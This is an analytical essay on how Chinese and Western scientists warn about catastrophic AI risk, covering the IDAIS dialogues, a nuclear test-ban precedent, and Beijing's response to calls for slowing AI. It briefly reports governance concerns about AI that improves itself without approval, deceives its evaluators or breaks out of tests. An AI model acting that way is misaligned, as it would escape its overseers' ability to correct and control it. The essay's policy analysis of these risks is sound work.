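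Neither man opposed every restriction. Gao made an exception for AI systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. Gong wanted to make it mandatory for companies to report incidents. Both men may agree with the signatories about which systems are intolerable but disagree about how much to slow the rest.

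Xue, who moderated the discussion, challenged Gao's exception by warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, regulators cannot restrict only the dangerous systems, because they will sometimes identify them too late. They would have to test many more models before release, and perhaps delay some that turn out to be harmless. Gao could reply that this would certainly be a burden, even though the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen. Better tests would reduce the disagreement, which is one reason both sides can support safety research.

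Other prominent scientists hold views between Yao's and Gao's, or disagree with them about something else. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who long led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has for years expected machines modelled on the brain to surpass people, which is close to Yao's starting point.

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposes what he calls the AI-45° law, which holds that an AI system's safety and capability should rise together, along a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. Zhou thinks safety has fallen behind, but also that too much caution for too long would hold back the technology. His formula fits easily with Xi's fast and steady horse, which may help it gain acceptance among officials.

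Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research and a colleague of Yao's at Tsinghua, puts more emphasis on the weaknesses of current methods. In a 2020 paper, *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, he and his co-authors argued for combining knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power to make AI more robust and easier to explain. On this view, safety depends largely on better research, so a general halt could delay the work needed to make AI safer.

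The Party press has also printed a challenge to Yao's description of AI as a new species. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine from the publisher of *Qiushi*, the CPC Central Committee's theory journal, that AI was a tool of production and not a form of "digital life". He thought panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. *Qiushi* published its essay on human survival five months later. Both positions were evidently acceptable in 2026, so scientists on either side could quote the Party's own publications.

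Chinese companies are a different kind of obstacle. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist describes AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, but they prohibit AI from improving itself only when it does so without explicit human approval and help, so Zhipu's plan would not necessarily break them. Still, the plan shows that a voluntary red line may do little to restrain a company that agrees with it in principle.

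### What China's nuclear weapons scientists achieved

An earlier group of Chinese scientists also met American colleagues while working for the state. In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee began regular talks with a Chinese group that included designers of China's nuclear weapons. A few years later, governments began negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests.

The treaty was a bad deal for China militarily. When negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, China had carried out about 40 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. China kept testing during the talks and demanded an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, a demand it dropped in June 1996. It held its last test that July and signed the treaty in September.

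In a 1996 article in *The China Journal*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined how far contact with foreigners explains changes in Chinese arms control policy. He distinguished learning, in which policymakers come to see their interests differently, from adaptation, in which they pursue the same interests by new means. He found that the changes up to then were mostly adaptation.

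Johnston's book *Social States* (2008) distinguishes three ways international contact can change a government's behaviour. Officials may copy procedures they need to take part, they may want approval and fear isolation, or they may be persuaded that they were wrong. Johnston explained China's signature mainly by the desire for approval and fear of isolation. Most countries wanted the ban, and Chinese leaders did not want to be seen as wrecking it. He argued that the growing number of Chinese arms control experts still mattered, because they gave the government people who understood the negotiations, and many of them had an interest in China taking part.

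The weapons scientists' best-known intervention, however, was to urge faster testing. The bomb designers Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min gave the leadership this advice in 1986, before the meetings with the Americans began. They expected the superpowers to agree to a ban once they no longer needed tests, which would leave China stuck with inferior designs. Chinese accounts credit this internal report with giving the programme a decade to finish its most important work. By 1996 the leaders had less to lose by signing a ban, partly because their scientists had helped them prepare for it by testing more.

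CnAISDA fits Johnston's account rather well. Other countries' institutes were meeting without a Chinese counterpart, so China created one that could attend. Concern for reputation is much less likely to produce a Chinese rule on loss of control, because no treaty on it is open for signature and most other countries have no such rule either. If many governments adopted such a rule, Chinese scientists would have a stronger argument for one at home.

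The nuclear scientists also had advantages that Yao and Xue lack. The state could not build its weapons without them, and few outsiders could contradict them on what another test would add. In AI, Gao and the companies that build the models can contradict Yao. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a finished test series, after which scientists could tell the leadership that China has what it needs and can safely stop.

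One of the nuclear scientists' less dramatic achievements was a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which the American committee and its Chinese partners published in 2008 so that negotiators would know what the other side meant. Beijing and Washington will need something similar for the mechanism they announced in 2026 for notifying each other of AI incidents. According to Free Press Journal, Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents to report. CnAISDA's members could do much of that work without asking the Party to choose between development and safety.

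## How does their freedom compare with that of Western scientists?

Chinese and Western scientists are about equally free to say that AI could kill everyone. They differ much more in what they can do next, especially if they want to pressure their own government.

For each act, the table gives a real case if one is known. A single case shows that someone did it, but not that others could do it safely.

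| Act | Chinese scientists | Western scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of extinction | Andrew Yao, at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai | Geoffrey Hinton, repeatedly since 2023 |
| Criticise one's own government by name | No AI scientist known; the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance and lost her social media account | Google and OpenAI staff, who accused the Department of War of trying to divide AI companies |
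| Back or oppose a bill | Legal scholars published their own draft AI law in 2024; Lao opposed a national internet ID, and authorities deleted her posts | Bengio, Hinton and Russell backed a California safety bill in 2024; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it |
| Testify | No public hearing known at home; Zeng Yi briefed the UN Security Council | Bengio and Russell, before a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 |
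| Found a campaign group | None known | Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Resign in protest | None known | Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 |
| Advise leaders privately | Xue Lan, as a State Council counsellor | Bengio, who has served on Canada's federal advisory council on AI |
| Chair a neutral assessment | No independent one known; Zeng reportedly co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the government launched | Bengio, for the International AI Safety Report |

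Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Chinese scholars try to shape legislation too. In March 2024 a group led by Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft of a national AI law. More recently, academics with government links proposed making AI providers prove that they were not responsible for a harm, according to Samm Sacks (2026) of the think tank New America. At present the victim has to prove that the provider was responsible. The change would place a significant burden on Chinese companies, so academics can evidently ask for strict rules. Opposing a rule that the security authorities want is riskier, as Lao found.

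At a Senate hearing, politicians from both parties question scientists in public, and anyone can quote the answers later. The nearest Chinese equivalent is probably a lecture to the Politburo, which takes place in private.

Hinton said he left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company, though his departure is sometimes called a protest. Coxon's resignation was more clearly a protest. He quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans, and gave up unvested shares, according to NDTV. A Chinese researcher who resigned for the same reason might well keep that reason private, and outsiders would not necessarily know it.

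### Bengio's double role

Bengio campaigns for a policy while also chairing a survey of the evidence that makes no policy recommendations. For the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the panel that China and other governments helped to nominate gave only technical feedback, and the writing team decided the report's content. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent Bengio's views, although he has ultimate responsibility for it.

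Someone who dislikes Bengio's campaigning could reasonably worry that it affects the report. It is some reassurance that Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, are both well-known critics of predictions that AI will soon escape human control. The report also warns that governments can act too early and get stuck with measures that don't work, a risk that campaigners rarely emphasise.

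Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were again senior advisers, and their task, like Hinton's and Russell's, was to review a draft. Their nationality and employer made no formal difference in that role.

A Chinese scientist would find it much harder than Bengio does to chair such a report while also demanding a treaty. If Yao did both, many foreigners would ask whether he was speaking for the Chinese government, while few people ask whether Bengio speaks for the Canadian government.

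### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Nobody at a Chinese company signed on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that evening, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The 267 anonymous signatories also gave their employers, none of which was Chinese. Willison reports that the total later reached 1,324.

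This is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers think. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the letter was addressed to Washington and that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down. A Chinese engineer who signed would have been asking a rival government to lead on a policy his own did not support.

The letter is also weak evidence that Western employees can defy their employers. OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a public statement in which the company endorsed the letter's aim. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because they feared attention from the public or the immigration authorities more than from their managers.

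The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence is a harder test, because it would have stopped work that the companies were openly pursuing. By that November, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed it, but none of the three companies' leaders had, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). "Pacing the Frontier" received 1,054 first-day signatures from the same companies, counting all of Google's staff rather than only DeepMind's. The two texts circulated differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but many more employees signed the text that their bosses had approved.

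Peng Zhang of Zhipu is the only company leader the institute lists as having signed the 2025 statement, so in that case the head of a Chinese company went further in public than the heads of the American ones.

A few people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" criticised their employers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely.

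Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, came fairly close to this in a blog post of 13 September 2026. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would carry on, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He feared that a few technology companies would control the best AI. He also started a remark about communism but broke it off with a joke about the censors.

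But Liu defended DeepSeek and directed his anger at Anthropic, comparing its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Five days later the post was still online, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Chinese researchers can evidently complain about the race in public, at least when they mainly blame foreigners.

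### What limits Western scientists

Company contracts are the most direct limit on what Western AI scientists can say. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Until shortly before then, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the threat.

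Such contracts do not bind a professor like Russell, but his field depends on a few sources of money. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which has funded the Safe AI Forum. ChinaTalk expects Western philanthropy for AI safety to pass $1 billion a year after Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Much of the new money would come from people made rich by the companies that safety researchers are supposed to criticise. There is little evidence that donors have silenced anyone, but researchers can guess what a donor wants and adjust what they say, as Chinese professors do with officials.

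American scientists must also follow research-security rules. Under a presidential memorandum of January 2021, researchers who want federal money have to disclose their foreign posts and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from federal research grants. An American AI professor who held a post at Tsinghua similar to Xue's at Carnegie Mellon would have to declare it in a federal grant application and might not get the grant.

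Mistakes in these forms can have serious consequences. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on charges of hiding ties to China. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. American scientists of Chinese origin have the most reason to fear such a case, and they are also best able to talk to Chinese colleagues in their own language.

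Some Americans face travel bans. In November 2024 the governor of Texas forbade state employees, including professors at public universities, to travel to China for work. Those professors could not attend an IDAIS meeting in Beijing or Shanghai on university business, whereas Russell, at a public university in California, could.

Export controls also affect private conversations. Published research is generally exempt, but an American who gives a Chinese colleague controlled technical information without a licence can break the law. So both sides at a dialogue have legal reasons to talk about general dangers rather than the details of an unreleased system.

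Western scientists can also lose their positions for voicing criticism. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about a paper by Helen Toner, a member of the company's board, that compared OpenAI's safety practices unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner left the board soon afterwards, though mainly because she and other directors had tried and failed to dismiss Altman.

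Western scientists can lose a great deal by speaking out, but they can usually find someone else to pay them, which is much harder in China. Gebru opened her own research institute a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from foundations, and Toner kept working at a Washington think tank.

Western scientists can also criticise their governments by name with less risk. In the letter against the Department of War, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees wrote that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. No comparable letter from Chinese AI engineers about their own military is known.

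### Can Chinese scientists only broker?

Chinese scientists can advocate, as Western ones can, and are not limited to brokering. Yao's warning in Shanghai shows this, because he was neither surveying policy options nor carrying a message.

A wish to please foreigners may explain some such statements in Chinese scientists' academic papers, but it doesn't explain a speech given in China. In the online discussion *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, one contributor claims that Chinese scientists have learned which words get their papers published in the West.

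In Pielke's terms, honest brokering may be harder for Chinese scientists than advocacy, because an advocate can choose an option the government tolerates.

Chinese scientists cannot easily organise. Wang notes that they can give advice within permitted limits, but that this does not create independent centres of pressure on the government. In the United States, a scientist's warning can lead to a lawsuit, a union demand or a campaign by parents, whereas Yao mostly has to persuade officials directly.

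Politics may not be the only reason. In a November follow-up to their 2026 essay "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China", the blogger jacquesthibs suggested that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. Chan similarly writes in *China is scared of AI* that these companies have limited computing power and think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. People who believe this have little reason to campaign for a slowdown.

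Others emphasise money or culture. ChinaTalk describes ambitious young people in Beijing who would gladly work on AI safety full-time if anyone paid them. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) points to the power of shame, a cynical view of human nature and a nationalism rooted in past humiliation. This cultural explanation is the weakest of the explanations, because alkjash left China at four and relies largely on family and popular entertainment.

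None of them fits Yao very well. He clearly takes the danger seriously, and he has money, staff and fame. He has not started a campaign, which suggests that political limits matter in his case, though most Western professors who share his fears have not started one either.

### Does access lead to decisions?

Xue can probably reach a minister more easily than Russell can, and a second common claim is that such access makes up for these limits on Chinese insiders. But access matters only if it changes decisions, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it does because internal reports are secret.

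In one of the best-documented cases, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, in March 1986, urging the country to keep up with foreign advances in technology. Deng approved their proposal within two days, and it became the 863 Programme, which funded Chinese research for decades. Their access to Deng produced a quick decision, but they were asking for something the leadership already wanted, whereas Yao and Xue want limits on an industry it is trying to grow.

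Chinese scientists had more success calling for restraint after He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. More than 100 of them condemned the work in an open letter and called for stricter supervision. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. The scandal probably mattered more than the letter, and no strategic industry depended on such experiments. Still, these scientists called for stricter supervision publicly, so private access was not their only way to influence policy.

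On AI, most of the evidence so far is of influence on guidance. The September 2026 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of tests, and it asks developers to check safety during training. But it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to watch that training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

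China's ten leading AI firms have no legal duty to report the results of safety evaluations, and only five did so between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. More would probably have reported results if scientists' private access were very effective.

Western scientists have a mixed record too. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Campaigning by scientists probably helped, but the new law also left out much of what companies had disliked in SB 1047. Company leaders may have the best private access in Washington. According to Axios, Altman said in July 2026 that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

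The evidence does not show that Chinese scientists achieve more through access than Western scientists do through campaigning. The effects of access may be harder to see, so it remains uncertain whether the Chinese scientists' memos work.

### After a joint meeting

The difference becomes awkward when scientists from both systems sign the same statement. After the London meeting, Bengio and Russell were free to promote the statement in newspapers, ask legislators to adopt it and criticise governments that ignored it. Yao and Zhang could discuss it publicly in general terms and report it to their superiors, which Tsinghua's travel rules require anyway, but they could hardly campaign publicly against Beijing for ignoring it.

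Western participants may therefore underestimate what their Chinese colleagues do in private. Chinese participants can read their Western colleagues' articles but may overestimate how much these influence Washington.

A secret memo, however persuasive, also cannot create the common knowledge that Guest and colleagues wanted from a joint text. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thought this common knowledge would make coordination possible.

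Foreign campaigning can also make the Chinese participants' work harder. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. If a Western signatory uses the London text to attack Beijing, an official may treat the next memo from Yao or Xue as foreign pressure. But foreign recognition can help. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits Chinese experts' attendance at Bletchley Park and signatures on the 2023 extinction statement with making AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

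Participants could reduce the problem by discussing, before they leave, what each will do with the text. A Chinese scientist may be unable to promise a newspaper article or share a memo, but he could perhaps say what kind of office will receive the proposal and what wording would help it there. His Western colleagues could then avoid presenting it at home as a way to restrain China.

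## How does the Chinese government read joint statements?

Chinese officials have said almost nothing in public about IDAIS. State-owned media have reported favourably on its texts, and Tsinghua publishes them. The closest thing to an official reaction came in September 2026, when the foreign ministry and two state newspapers responded to an American call to slow development of the most advanced AI.

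### Quiet ministries, friendly news reports

China's foreign ministry promotes the state's own forums and texts, and does not seem to have mentioned IDAIS publicly, even when it had an easy opportunity. On 26 July 2025, just after the scientists had met in Shanghai, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at a governance meeting in the same city. He presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, as the blueprint for governing AI, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). A year later, the ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, described the World AI Conference as China's platform for international exchange, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

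Officials have paid more attention to the scientists than to their statements. On 24 July 2025 Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and its most powerful official, met Hinton and other foreign experts. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes them as guests of the World AI Conference, though Hinton was also in the city for IDAIS.

Two days later, Hinton, Yao and Bengio took part in a session held by CnAISDA. A vice mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission gave speeches, according to the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025). The centre head's presence fits Singer and colleagues' guess that the commission backs CnAISDA. Several Chinese institutions released a new version of the industry's voluntary safety commitments at the session, which now covered international cooperation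 and the risks of the most advanced models. Officials were thus willing to appear beside IDAIS signatories at an event with a Chinese host and a Chinese text.

State-owned media have also covered the scientists' own text. On 29 July 2025 Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times group, reported that the Shanghai statement was the first to call on governments and researchers worldwide to keep advanced AI aligned and under human control. The article, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025), added that the earlier Beijing statement had urged the industry to put a *jinguzhou* on AI, the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in a classic Chinese novel. The word usually suggests a restraint that the wearer needs.

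Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* repeats the claim about a "first global call", so both outlets probably drew on the organisers' press release. Yicai also says the scientists drafted the statement during the World AI Conference, but they had finished before the conference, which ran from 26 to 28 July according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The mistake makes the statement look like a product of the official event. In the same article, Yao praised Shanghai as a potential world centre for AI safety governance, which gives the city government a reason to like such meetings whatever it thinks about loss of control.

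Coverage of Bengio's International AI Safety Report follows a similar pattern. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, a February 2026 article in the state-owned China Daily, Xu (2026) reported on a Washington seminar about the report and made the need for stronger international coordination the central theme.

Neither the press coverage nor the ministries' silence shows whether the government approves. A news report on a technology page carries less political weight than an editorial, and much less than a ministry's statement. Officials don't have to answer an unofficial text, and if they endorsed one, they might have to defend its demands to Chinese companies. Condemning one would embarrass Yao, whom Xi has publicly praised. Officials may also not care much. Whatever they wrote after the scientists briefed them in Beijing and Shanghai remains secret.

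### How Tsinghua presents the texts

Zhang's institute at Tsinghua has publicised the statements from the start. When it announced the first one, it named the leading signatories and mentioned that only some participants had signed (Tsinghua AIR, 2023). Ten days after the Venice meeting ended, the institute reposted a notice about it from the organisers' Chinese social media account, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (Tsinghua AIR, 2024).

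Notices of the London meeting took longer to appear. The institute published its notice on 27 May 2026, more than five weeks after the meeting, and Yao's institute followed with one in English on 3 June. Translation, internal approval or slow organisers may have caused the delay.

Both London notices summarise the statement's priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards and building the capacity to evaluate models. Neither summary mentions the legal compact or the delays to model releases, the demands most likely to trouble a Chinese company. Tsinghua University did not hide these demands, since the Chinese notice includes the full text, but an official who read only the summary would learn mainly that famous scientists want countries to work together to defend themselves against criminals and terrorists.

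The Chinese translation reinforces this impression a little. In English, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts". In Chinese, they ask states to commit to making those efforts jointly.

Tsinghua handled a more political event in much the same way. On 30 April 2026 Xue and Max Tegmark spoke at "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation", a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, titled its report *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The report's opening sentence mentions the scholars' joint warning about potential existential risks, so the institute evidently saw no need to conceal that a State Council counsellor had joined such a warning in front of American politicians. But it chose a title that could belong to a foreign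 ministry speech and would sound familiar to officials in Beijing.

### Beijing's reaction to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Amodei wrote that slowing development worldwide would need China's cooperation. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

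The Global Times replied on Sunday. Its editorial, Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI*, described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper objected to three of Amodei's measures:

- the ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them;
- a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another;
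- tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights.

The newspaper also objected to the order of Amodei's plan, which by its account was to widen the American lead first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing afterwards. Yet the same editorial shares one of his concerns, listing "the danger of technological runaway" among the challenges facing all of humanity.

China Daily followed with an editorial on Monday 14 September. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes it as calling the proposal and the support for it "a coordinated play". The newspaper accused the Americans of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The first charge was easy to support, because Amodei had openly asked for the restrictions. The charge about investors is weaker, since a promise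 to slow down could just as easily alarm them.

China Daily compared the proposed cooperation between the three companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it added. But it wanted China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

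The same day, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about American AI companies describing China's AI development as a threat to the United States, according to the state television reporters 朱 and 王 (2026) in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*. In Chinese, Guo spoke of people spreading "all kinds of threat narratives" (*gezhong weixie xushi*), and he was most likely rejecting the idea that China is dangerous rather than the idea that AI is. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him in English as criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which is easy to misread as dismissing fears about AI.

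Guo's statement on Tuesday supports this interpretation. Asked about the American industry's warnings, he said that AI's incredible speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He supported a leading role for the United Nations and said that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He did not offer to slow Chinese development.

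Earlier events also contributed to the anger that week. A few days before the essay, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on AI.

On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had already attacked Anthropic in a long post that began by quoting Amodei's prediction that AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account also said that, as a condition for the coming official talks between the two countries, the United States should first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.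 The account is not a ministry, so this may have been a bargaining position or only a commentator's opinion. The demand for audits partly resembles the 2024 IDAIS statement from Beijing, whose signatories wanted international audits of every country's AI rules, including China's.

### What makes a text acceptable?

Amodei's essay called for both a slowdown and measures against China, so it is impossible to tell from the reaction which of the two Beijing minded more. But containment alone had already been enough to provoke state media. In May 2026 Anthropic urged Washington in a policy paper to take tougher measures to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the company for this and complained that it had not advocated dialogue instead.

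The opposite case, a proposal to slow AI development without containing China, is harder to find. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence comes closest. Yao signed it, it would have applied to every country, and Chinese officials are not known to have attacked it. They may have tolerated it because it was fair to China, or ignored it because nobody was about to adopt it. Even an equal halt would put Beijing at a disadvantage, because it would stop development while American companies were ahead.

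Other official answers show more clearly what Beijing wants to hear. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens. Guo responded that China opposes drawing lines by ideology, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). China would raise the same objection to a joint statement that divided the world into democracies and autocracies.

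Beijing is also wary of an exclusive arrangement with the United States. When a reporter mentioned in June 2026 that many people in the industry wanted the two countries to cooperate on AI, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning replied that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers", China Daily reports. She then turned to China's global initiative and its annual conference. Xi's audience at that conference in 2026 included the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China presents itself to such governments as the power that will share AI with them, and an agreement reached without them would undermine that image.

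Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, separates AI competition with the United States over chips, computing power, models and export controls from shared risks such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control over AI agents. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he proposes practical arrangements only for the shared risks. IDAIS texts deal almost entirely with those risks, and the signatories have probably kept them that way deliberately.

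The London statement of April 2026 is a useful check on this pattern.

| Subject | Official Chinese line | London statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Accepts it | A "common threat" from non-state actors |
| United Nations | Should lead | Absent; Interpol is the only international body named |
| Developing countries | Should share in AI and in governing it | Present only indirectly, as regions with weak biosecurity |
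| Halt to development | No support for one | None; releases wait for testing and repairs |
| Export controls | Rejects them | Absent, but "validated users" get access to some capabilities first |
| Who takes part | All countries, without ideological blocs | All states, with special responsibility for the US, China and other capable countries |
| Open models | Encourages them | Delay is particularly important for them |

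The signatories avoided most of what Beijing rejects but included little of what it asks for. Tsinghua published the text anyway, which suggests that scientists do not have to praise the UN or mention the Global South, and mainly have to avoid treating China as the problem. A university's decision to publish is only indirect evidence of the government's view.

The proposed delay for open-weight models is one of two parts of the statement that could still cause trouble. In his conference speech in July 2026, Xi made openness and innovation the first of his four points and urged countries to encourage open source (full text in People's Daily, 2026). Chinese companies have gained a great deal of influence through open models. About 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face, meaning models that developers have adapted from existing ones, now have a Chinese base, according to the Trivium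 China Podcast, from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. A rule that delayed open models would weaken one of Beijing's best arguments to developing countries. The official position may be changing, however. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of Xi's speech, mentions media reports that China might restrict some access to its open models.

Access is also an awkward issue. The London signatories wanted to limit the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to validated users, and to give trusted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. They did not say who would validate users or whether nationality would matter. If American companies and agencies made those decisions, they could easily exclude Chinese laboratories, and Beijing could reasonably see the arrangement as effectively an export control.

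### Red lines or graded responses?

Some Chinese security experts accept the danger but doubt that fixed red lines are the best way to deal with it. Liu Chong, for example, prefers graded responses. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security.

A red line sets the same clear limit for everyone, and a government that crosses it cannot easily deny having done so. But drawing one means deciding in advance which capability is intolerable, and tests of AI systems often give uncertain results. With graded responses, a worrying result might lead first to more monitoring, then to restricted access, and only in the worst case to withdrawal. A security ministry would probably like this discretion. But foreigners would find it harder to tell whether China was keeping its word, because officials could always argue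 that a case was not yet serious enough.

The scientists have moved some way in this direction, from the absolute prohibitions of their 2024 Beijing statement to the thresholds and tiered oversight they asked for in London. If officials close to the security ministry think as Liu does, they will find the London approach easier to accept.

CICIR's experts also worry about who controls the technology. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Li warns that such breakthroughs concentrate power in a few technology giants and may intensify competition between states. A reader with this worry may see a proposal that lets American developers decide when a model is safe as part of the danger.

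### Standing abroad or real concern?

A cynical explanation for Beijing's tolerance of the dialogues is that they improve China's reputation while requiring almost nothing of it. The statements are not binding, and China benefits when foreign Turing Award winners treat it as a responsible partner. China's wider diplomacy fits this explanation. In summer 2026 it launched an international organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai with about thirty countries, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). After CnAISDA's debut in Paris, Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, complained that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for cooperation, a complaint that made China look open by comparison.

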